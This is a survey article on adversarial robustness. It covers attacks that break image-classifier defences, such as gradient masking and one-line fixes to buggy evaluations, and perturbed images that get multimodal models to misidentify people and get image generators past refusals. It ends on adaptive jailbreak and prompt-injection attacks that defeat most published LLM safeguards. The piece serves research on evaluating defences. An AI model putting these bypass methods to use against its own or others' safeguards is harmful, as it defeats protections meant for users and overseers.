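# Adversarial Robustness: Why Attacks on Machine-Learning Models Are Hard to Rule Out

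## What is an adversarial example, and what would it mean to be safe from one?

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. It can be a photograph with its pixel values slightly altered until an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories) labels it an ostrich, a malicious file padded until a malware detector passes it, or a prompt that gets a chatbot to give instructions its developer trained it to withhold. A model is adversarially robust to the extent that its outputs stay right when someone is trying to make them wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that most papers proposing a defence soon turned out to be mistaken, and attributes much of this to the difficulty of testing a defence properly.

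### Early findings

The first adversarial examples came from spammers, who misspelled the words that filters looked for and padded their messages with words from legitimate mail. Researchers were publishing on such tricks by 2004, but mostly dealt with simple filters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented at a conference in Prague in 2013) gave a method that also worked on more complicated models. Its main target was a detector that judged PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so the attack only added keywords. It followed the gradient, the direction of change in the input that moves the detector's score fastest, until the malicious file scored as harmless. A linear detector almost always failed after five to ten additions. An attacker who had never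 seen the detector's internals could train a stand-in on 100 sample files, attack that, and do only slightly worse.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. Changes too slight to notice made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label a random selection of photographs "ostrich". On handwritten digits, random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. Examples built for one digit classifier also produced error rates of 2% to 87% on the others, depending on the pair, and many fooled networks trained on entirely separate images.

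Szegedy and colleagues thought of adversarial examples as rare pockets of inputs that random sampling would hardly ever hit, and others suspected that deep networks were simply too nonlinear. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the networks behave too much like linear models, which is enough to produce adversarial examples in a space with thousands of dimensions.

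### The worst-case game

Calling a model safe requires specifying the attacker. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. The attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer (a "targeted" attack). A malware author, for instance, wants the scanner to label a malicious program harmless, and gains nothing if it flags a harmless program as dangerous. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs.

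A threat model usually limits how far the attacker may move an input from the original. The largest change allowed is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and researchers measure it in one of two main ways. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, which makes 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attacker can change every one of those numbers by up to 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can change one number by half its range, or all 3,072 by a little over 2 steps each.

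The budget has to be small because the right answer must stay the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may shift every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could get right. Nobody expects real attackers to respect such a limit. It is nearly irrelevant for malware, where what matters is that the altered program still runs. Carlini and colleagues concede that the distance-bounded setting is a poor match for real threats, but defend it because it is precise and because a model that fails within a tiny budget will almost certainly fail when the attacker has more freedom.

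With the rules fixed, robustness becomes the outcome of a game in two moves. The defender picks the model. The attacker then looks at that model and picks, for each test input, the worst alternative within the budget. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still gets right:

robust accuracy = the share of pairs (x, y) for which f(x′) = y for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here f is the model, x an input, y its correct label and d the distance. Mądry and colleagues write the defender's problem in terms of loss, a number that is high when the model is badly wrong:

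minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over permitted changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. The order matters a good deal, because the attacker gets to respond to the finished model and the defender never gets to respond to the attack. Seen from the attacker's side the usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets on which an attack achieves its goal.

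Ordinary accuracy is an average, so anyone can estimate it by testing a few thousand random examples and counting the errors. Sampling doesn't work for the worst case, because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Someone deliberately searching for one may find it immediately.

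### Why tiny changes add up

The difference between the effects of random noise and a deliberate attack is easy to compute for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and chooses the class by the sign of the total. Suppose the classifier has 3,072 inputs, every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and the L-infinity budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314.

The attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by the full budget and lowers each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the score by only 0.02 × 0.0314, or about 0.00063, but all 3,072 changes together raise it by about 1.93.

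If a coin flip decides the direction of each change instead, the changes are as large as before, but about half push the score up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and the typical shift grows with the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is about 55 here, so the typical shift is 55 × 0.00063, or roughly 0.035. If a picture's score is 1.5 away from the boundary between two classes, the attacker can change the predicted class with room to spare, while random changes would have to produce a shift more than forty standard deviations from the average.

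In general, with n inputs and weights of size m, the worst shift is ε × m × n and the typical random shift is ε × m × √n. Their ratio is √n, which grows with every added dimension and is about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Scaling down all the weights doesn't help, because that shrinks both shifts and the score in the same proportion. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derives the same square-root law for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights and reports that deep image networks follow the predicted bounds closely. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) had already extended the comparison between random and worst-case noise to nonlinear models.

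Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on real classifiers. With a generous budget of 0.25, the corresponding attack raised the error rate of a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. They also trained a neural network on randomly perturbed digits to try to make it more robust, but it still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial ones, depending on the kind of noise. The linear account therefore predicts attacks that work, but it may not fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the field was still struggling to understand why these vulnerabilities exist.

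### How an attacker searches

For a linear model, the best attack takes a single step, because the gradient is the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues applied that step to neural networks and called it the fast gradient sign method. But a network's loss surface is curved, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one a short way along. Projected gradient descent, the standard white-box attack on image classifiers, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

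1. Start from the original picture plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the model's weights; here the weights stay put and the picture moves.
3. Shift every pixel value by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget. This is the "projection".
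5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds. Repeat the whole run from other random starts if time allows, and keep the most damaging result.

In symbols, with step size α and Π for the projection, each round computes

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇L(θ, x(t), y) ) ]

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2 brightness levels each and limited the total change to each pixel to 8 levels. Biggio and colleagues had used a similar method on PDF files, where the search also followed the gradient and stepped back whenever the file had changed too much.

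### The same problem in language models

Two kinds of attack dominate work on language models. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that both are instances of a problem the field had already studied for a decade. In both, the developer chooses a model and its safeguards first, and the attacker then looks for the worst input.

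A text attack has no original picture to stay close to, so there is no natural ε. Any text might be the attack, and research groups have no agreed budget for comparing their defences. It is also unclear what counts as an attack. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt that simply asks a model to repeat some harmful text, which produces harmful output but reveals no interesting weakness.

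Scoring attacks is harder still, because a program can count misclassified pictures, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. People without expertise can't reliably tell whether bomb-making instructions would work, for example. Researchers therefore often use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many such judges count any answer short of a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. An attack may fool the judge along with the target. And a defence that uses a copy of the judge to block whatever it would flag gets a perfect score by construction. Some prompt injections are easier to score, such as those whose hidden instruction is to print a fixed phrase.

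The search is also harder, both for attackers and for people testing a defense. Text comes in discrete pieces, so an attacker can't change a word by 3%. One well-known gradient-based method takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each, to find a suffix of only 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Nasr and colleagues observed in 2025 that skilled people working by trial and error routinely beat the automated methods. For image classifiers, the opposite had been true. A failed automated attack is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an image classifier.

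Rando and colleagues report that some researchers see the newer problem of defending language models as simpler, because the defender only has to prevent certain behaviour, whatever the context, while a robust classifier must get every label right. This view has some merit, since a language model can refuse to answer and a standard classifier cannot, though a model that refuses everything is safe but useless.

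### What a test can show

A successful attack settles the matter: the defence fails on that input, and anyone can check. A failed attack shows that this attack failed. A better one may exist, and the tester has no way of knowing from the failure alone. It follows that

robust accuracy proved ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the strongest attack tried

Testing can only lower the upper bound. Raising the lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within the threat model can change the output on a given input.

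The results of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show that a network's measured accuracy under attack can fall as the search for adversarial examples becomes more thorough. They trained a network on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, and it classified 87.3% of untouched test pictures correctly. The same network scored 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under projected gradient descent with 7 steps, and 45.8% with 20 steps. Had they stopped at one step, they would have reported a figure at least ten points too high. They did more than most to rule out a still better attack, restarting the search 100,000 times on individual pictures and finding no outliers, but they acknowledged that isolated worse inputs could exist.

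In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the difference between a model's true worst-case loss and the loss that a particular attack achieves the model's "obscurity" to that attack. This difference always makes the defence look more robust than it is, and it can be huge. One defence, PixelDefend, kept 75% accuracy against the attack in its original evaluation but under 10% against theirs. Biggio and colleagues had found a mild case years earlier. Their neural-network malware detectors seemed much more robust than the others because the score was nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient gave the attack's search little direction. When they added a term that drew the search towards known harmless files, it made progress and evasion rose. This effect, later named gradient masking, makes attack algorithms fail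 even though the adversarial examples remain.

The same difficulty applies to computer security in general. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but can never establish that it is secure. A proof can establish security, but only under assumptions about what the attacker can and cannot do, and a real attacker may violate them. Carlini and colleagues stress a further limit for classifiers, which is that a typical certificate covers only the particular inputs someone has checked and guarantees nothing about new ones.

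### What to assume the attacker knows

If only attacks that someone has tried count as evidence, it matters a great deal how much the testers know about the model. Cryptographers settled a similar question long ago. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns its design, so that only the key has to be secret. Designs leak, and replacing a whole system is slow and expensive, whereas changing a key is easy.

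Applied to machine learning, Kerckhoffs's principle means that an evaluator should assume the attacker knows the defence. The evaluator should therefore use an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Running existing attack software with its default settings doesn't qualify, because its developers tuned it against earlier defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) states that a convincing threat model should at least grant the attacker knowledge of the model's architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to send it queries.

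A defence can legitimately keep some secrets from an attacker, but Carlini and colleagues ask that each secret be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A defence can keep secret the random numbers it draws afresh for each input, as long as the attacker knows how it draws them. A fixed random vector that the defence adds to every output doesn't meet these conditions, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output they expected from the one they got.

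The same reasoning applies to computing power. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* does not count a model as more robust because breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues allow that a defence could in principle rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does. But a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break within a day has a far smaller safety margin than encryption.

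## Why have so many defences of image classifiers failed?

Researchers have broken most of the image defences they have seriously tried to break, often several at a time. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in 2020, and Francesco Croce and colleagues broke nine more in 2022. By early 2025 researchers had broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defences, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

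*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without proving it. Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
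| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 0% |
| Input transformations | crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off random neurons | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the picture's size and position at random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | detects inputs at unusual distances from their neighbours | 5% |
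| PixelDefend | moves the picture towards a more probable one | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the picture with the nearest one a generator can draw | 55% |
| Adversarial training | trains on attacked pictures | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | also trains on pictures attacked through an earlier model | 15% |

The datasets and budgets differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The last two defences held up because their papers claimed only the accuracy that remained after strong attacks. Both are forms of adversarial training, which is still the main kind of defence that has held up without a proof of robustness.

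### How the defences hid their adversarial examples

Projected gradient descent only works if the gradient points roughly towards an adversarial example. Thermometer encoding removes that guidance by replacing each pixel value with a row of binary digits. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break up the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. But a slight change to a pixel usually leaves the digits unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and where the digits do change, the encoding jumps. *Obfuscated Gradients* calls this a shattered gradient.

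An attacker can get round it by running the real defence to compute the output and using a smooth stand-in to compute the gradient. The technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation. Suppose a filter g cleans up each picture before the classifier f sees it. The filter's output looks much like its input, so the simplest stand-in is to pretend, for the gradient only, that g does nothing:

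∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

The stand-in makes each step of the attack slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. The attacker must still use the real defence to compute the model's output. Using the stand-in for that as well made the attack many times weaker against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend. With a suitable stand-in, the accuracy of thermometer encoding fell from a reported 50% to 0%. When combined with adversarial training, its accuracy fell from a reported 80% to 30%. Adversarial training alone achieved roughly 50%, so the encoding had made the model worse.

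Randomness misleads the attack in another way. If the defence resizes the picture at random, a gradient computed for one size may be wrong for the next. The attacker therefore averages over many random draws t, a method called expectation over transformation:

∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

Against stochastic activation pruning, averaging the gradient over 10 random draws at each step of the attack was enough to make it useful. The designers of random resizing had considered an attack that works across many sizes, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Averaging gradients over random resizings reduced their classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when an attack counted as a success only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

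PixelDefend and Defense-GAN run a long optimisation on every image, and a gradient passed back through so many steps shrinks to nothing or blows up. An attack that used a stand-in for the whole process when computing the gradient defeated PixelDefend. Defense-GAN was only partly broken. *Obfuscated Gradients* found adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce. A perfect version of the defence would have left these unchanged, but the real one finds the nearest such image only approximately, and this imprecision spoiled many of the attacks. A second attack succeeded 45% of the time.

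Detectors leave the classifier as it is and try to reject attacked inputs. This can stop an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who does know can look for an input that fools both models at once, by subtracting the detector's suspicion score D from the loss and adjusting the weight c between them:

maximise over permitted changes δ: L(x + δ, y) − c · D(x + δ)

If the detector is a neural network, the usual gradient search works on this sum as it does on the classifier alone. A classifier with a detector is a larger classifier with one extra label, "rejected", and detecting adversarial examples has been proved to be nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, if computing time is ignored. The detector in the 2018 batch failed against a simpler attack that ignored the detector. It missed adversarial examples that made the classifier very confident in the wrong label.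 Its designers had said that they didn't intend it as a defence.

### Sabre and the one-line breaks

Sometimes the gradient is useless because of a programming mistake. Sabre, a defence accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, filters each input before classifying it. It reportedly cut the success rate of the best attack on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) found that Sabre's evaluation code had wrapped the filter in a differentiable stand-in. The filter was already differentiable, so the wrapper replaced a good gradient with a poor one. Removing the wrapper meant editing one line of code, and it reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

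Three more versions of Sabre's code followed, and Carlini broke each with an equally small edit. The second version added a rounding step whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. Carlini used a stand-in for that gradient, which raised attack success on CIFAR-10 to 100%. The third version rounded pixel values to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero. Carlini turned the rounding off during the attack and back on for scoring, and accuracy again fell to 0%. The fourth version had no rounding, but the standard attack raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini put a minus sign in front of the step size, and accuracy fell to 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

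The second version kept some robustness on handwritten digits, where it rounded every pixel to black or white and the attack succeeded on only 21% of the pictures. But an earlier paper had reported an attack success rate of 13% against rounding alone, so the rest of Sabre seems to have contributed nothing there.

Sabre's creators replied that they had left attacks designed specifically against Sabre for future work, and that attacks without gradients fell outside their threat model. With the first point they concede most of the criticism, because the paper's figures cover only the attacks they ran. The second point is weak, because an attacker who can compute gradients can also choose not to use them.

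### One defence followed through

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence inspired by the small jittering movements of the human eye. Its evaluation was much more careful, which makes the defence's failure more instructive.

1. It copies each picture at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, adds noise, small shifts and colour changes, and stacks the copies into a single input.
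2. It attaches a small classifier to each layer of the network as well as to the last. An attack that makes the last layer mistake a dog for a car tends to leave the middle layers still seeing a dog.
3. It combines the layers' scores by a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score, so that no overconfident layer dominates, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers. For each class it then takes a middling score, such as the third highest, in place of the average.

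A combination of three such models kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, close to the best published result of 73.7%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it kept about 48%, five points above the previous best. Neither result used adversarial training, so the method would have been a new route to robustness. But the 72% was measured on only 128 test images, so its standard error is about four points.

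Fort and Lakshminarayanan had tested the defence with AutoAttack, which Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020 as a standard test that needs no tuning. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that help the attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. Attacks on the model even produced pictures that a person could recognise as the target class, as attacks on genuinely robust models often do.

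In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained their own models with the released code, because the larger models behind the headline figures weren't available. Under AutoAttack, their models kept an accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They then plotted the loss around a picture and found a surface full of spikes, on which a gradient search is unlikely to succeed. Holding the random choices constant smoothed out most of the spikes, which showed that the randomness had caused them. CrossMax also misled the search, so they built the attack on a copy of the model that replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers, then tried the resulting pictures on the real defence.

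| Attack, each row adding to the one above from the third on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, further steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

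None of these techniques was new. In the third row, simply running a basic attack for longer did better than AutoAttack. Croce and Hein had themselves described AutoAttack as a complement to adaptive attacks, not a replacement for them.

The first version of the re-evaluation also had a bug. It reported accuracy near zero, but the attack ran in rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. The change was almost 16/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255 after the full twenty. Fort found the mistake within weeks, and the attackers acknowledged it and corrected their figures. They now save the attacked pictures to disk and check them against the defence with a separate program.

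Fort's reply, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% for a stronger model on CIFAR-100 under correctly bounded adaptive attacks. Even if that result holds up, the original 48% was far too high. Fort also argued that some successful attacks may have changed what the picture shows. When Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of labels, most people chose the same labels as the model, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. If this were common, some of the model's answers would be unfairly counted as errors. But Fort showed the audience only two pictures, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own perturbations had no recognisable content.

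### Warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients* lists results that should make a reader distrust an evaluation. Most are suspect because a stronger attacker can do anything a weaker one can, so an attack that succeeds less often when given more power isn't using that power properly.

- An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds less than 100% of the time. Such an attacker could replace the picture with something else entirely, so every classifier should fail. Sabre's paper reported about 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture grey.
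- A larger budget brings no more success. Every change that the smaller budget allows, the larger one allows too.
- An attack that takes one step beats one that takes many. The longer attack has probably got stuck, as happened with Sabre.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although a white-box attacker could ignore the model's internals. Pictures attacked on another model reduced thermometer encoding with adversarial training to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.
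- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. If 100,000 random points near the picture include one, a directed search should have found it.

Accuracy that rises under attack is another sign that the attack was too weak. On a set of spoken commands, Sabre scored 84% without an attack and 96% under one. The Sabre paper attributes the increase to the defence filtering noisier inputs more heavily. That may be true, but an attacker who wanted mistakes could have caused more of them by leaving the inputs unchanged.

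These signs are easy to spot if you are looking for them. When Carlini gave GPT-4 a published checklist and pointed it to passages in the Sabre paper, it correctly identified two impossible results that the conference's reviewers had let through.

Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a more direct check. They retrain a model's last layer so that every picture is sure to have an adversarial example nearby, then run the evaluation's own attack on the retrained model. If the attack misses an example that is known to exist, it is too weak. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on the original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere", and its attack found the adversarial example only 60% of the time.

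Passing these checks isn't proof either, and *Obfuscated Gradients* warns that its list may not cover every case of gradient masking. Recognisable pictures produced by attacks can also mislead. They looked like evidence that "Ensemble everything everywhere" was robust, but an earlier defence called ME-Net had produced similar pictures before attackers found that it was only slightly robust.

### Recent attacks and defences

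*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can carry out such attacks on their own. It gives an agent a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and the agent must return altered versions within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The benchmark has 51 implementations from published research and 24 rewritten as clean teaching exercises.

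Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented the newest scores in July 2025. Their strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research defences, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%.

Most of the AI models' failures to break defences probably had little to do with the defences' robustness. In the earlier version of the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version didn't have. Giving the agent a published paper describing a successful attack on the defence made little difference. But when the gradient was misleading, the agent never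 found a way to correct it, so in 2025 it still lacked the central skill of the human attackers.

These scores are old, given how quickly AI agents improve. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods against language models. The paper proposes testing every new defence against such an automated search, as a minimum.

Some of the newest image defences aim only to stop black-box attackers who can read the model's scores. Such an attacker keeps any change to the image that shrinks the margin, which is the top class's score minus the runner-up's. An earlier defence, AAA ("adversarial attack on attackers"), distorts the reported margin so that it often rises when the true margin falls, but leaves the predicted label alone. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) cut AAA's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%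 with a simple adaptive attack. The attacker tries to lower the reported margin until progress stops, then tries to raise it, and keeps switching between the two.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that chooses the reported scores so that the gradient an attacker would infer from them points away from the true one. The reported margin jumps between two branches, one rising and one falling, so the attacker can't tell which direction to trust. The defence avoids random noise because an attacker can average it out with more queries.

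Both papers test their own defence against adaptive attacks and report good results. But both defences deliberately use gradient masking. They leave every predicted label unchanged, so every adversarial example still fools the classifier. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes no difference against attacks that use only the label. An attacker could also build the adversarial image on another model and then submit it. These defences can slow down one kind of attack, which may be useful, but they don't make the classifier more robust in the worst case.

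Building the picture on another model is how Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked six deployed multimodal models, which take pictures as well as text. The six included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. The attackers had only black-box access, so they used several public versions of CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers so that related ones lie close together. With f₁ to fₖ as the CLIP models, they solved

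maximise over x: Σ similarity( fᵢ(x), fᵢ(target) ), subject to |x − source| ≤ ε for every pixel value

using ordinary projected gradient descent and, in most cases, a budget of 8/255. A person sees the source picture, while the model responds as if it had been shown the target.

Researchers altered eight photographs of famous historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news", then asked several models whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake in 37.5% of trials, an image-generating version of Gemini 3 did so in all of them, and the other models fell in between. When four models were asked to name the public figures in 90 altered portraits, they failed to recognise the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the person the attacker had chosen in only 22% to 54%. Image generators that had refused to make cartoons of ten explicit photographs accepted 70% to 100%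 of the altered versions, depending on the model and the target.

The attack has limits. At half the usual budget, almost no portraits passed for the chosen person. Pictures of medicine boxes needed a budget of 32/255 because the models read printed text well. Even at 8/255, an attentive viewer can sometimes see the changes. The historical test used only eight photographs. Still, Zhang and colleagues deliberately used a technique from 2016 and did not try to improve it, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

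### A hard problem, or bad tests?

After breaking "Ensemble everything everywhere", Zhang and colleagues wrote that breaking a defence no longer takes new research ideas, only the rigorous use of known ones, and that the problems with current evaluations are mainly methodological. That suggests a reading of the whole record in which researchers have tested their defences badly and we have learned little about whether good defences exist.

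The share of defences that attackers break depends heavily on how well the designers test them. Suppose that researchers try 100 ideas, that 5 of them work, and that flawed tests make 30 of the other 95 look good. The researchers publish 35 defences, and attackers eventually break 30 of them, or 86%. With perfect tests, the researchers would publish only the 5 that work, and attackers would break none, even though the problem would be just as hard. Conferences may push the share of broken defences higher. Carlini suspects that reviewers find near-perfect robustness more tempting than a small improvement, and flawed tests tend to produce near-perfect results.

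A better measure of difficulty is how many ideas survive good testing, and the number is very small for a decade's work. Zhang and colleagues count three: adversarial training, methods that compute a certificate, and randomized smoothing. The search behind *AutoAdvExBench* found 1,652 papers that might propose a defence, though many are false matches or small variations on adversarial training, and most have probably never faced a serious attack.

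Bad testing explains why people believed in these defences, but not why they provided so little robustness. Six of the seven defences broken in the 2018 batch were left with accuracy between 0% and 9%, less than we would expect if their designers had merely exaggerated. PixelDefend added nothing to a model that already had adversarial training, and thermometer encoding made such a model worse.

Papers that report breaking ten defences out of ten, or thirteen out of thirteen, don't show what share of all defences would fail, because attackers choose which defences to test. They may choose the ones that look weak or the ones with the boldest claims. Carlini and colleagues also point out in the benchmark paper that researchers rarely regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so attackers publish when they can break many at once.

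This problem affects the 2018 batch less because the conference determined which defences were on the list. But the batch is small, so even if we treat it as a random sample of defences, seven failures out of nine are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 40% to 97%. The batch also left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security, and it included the detector that nobody had proposed as a defence.

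*AutoAdvExBench* comes closest to an unselected sample, because its designers chose defences that had working code and differed from one another, without regard to whether they looked breakable. Its 37% is better read as a lower bound on the share of defences that can be broken than as an estimate of that share, because many of the agents' failures were software failures. Agents that could reliably run old code and repair misleading gradients would give the field its first failure rate for ordinary published defences that no attacker had picked in advance.

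## How have language-model safeguards fared against attackers who adapt?

Most published safeguards for language models have failed once attackers adapted to them, as the image defences did. The broadest test so far is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues released in October 2025 and presented at the USENIX Security 2026 conference. They attacked twelve defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The best contrary evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its safeguard classifiers, separate models that block harmful requests or answers, have withstood thousands of hours of paid attacks with few serious failures.

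### Twelve defences

| Approach | Defence | What it does | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | marks off trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | adds wording tuned to discourage harmful answers | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | trains the model against known jailbreaks | 100% |
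| Training | StruQ | trains the model to ignore instructions inside data | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | does the same for agents that use tools | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | flags injected instructions with a small classifier | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | same approach, different training data | 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | same approach, different training data | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Google's proprietary filter | 90% |
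| Secret signal | Data Sentinel | checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key | over 80% |
| Secret signal | MELON | runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

The rows aren't comparable because each defence was tested on the benchmark from its own paper or a similar one. The filter figures are for filters protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Data Sentinel figure is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which it did instead of the user's.

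All the attacks propose candidates, score the results, and use the best to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues did this in four ways. The first follows gradients, as with images, but they found it unreliable on text and used it against only one defence. The second trains an attacking language model by reinforcement learning, which favours whatever scored well. The third has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth relies on people. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand.

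The gap between fixed and adaptive tests was largest for the prompting defences. The main benchmark was AgentDojo, in which an agent does simulated office tasks while reading text that an attacker may have altered. The benchmark's ready-made attack had a success rate as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The automated search raised the attack success rate above 95% for both defences.

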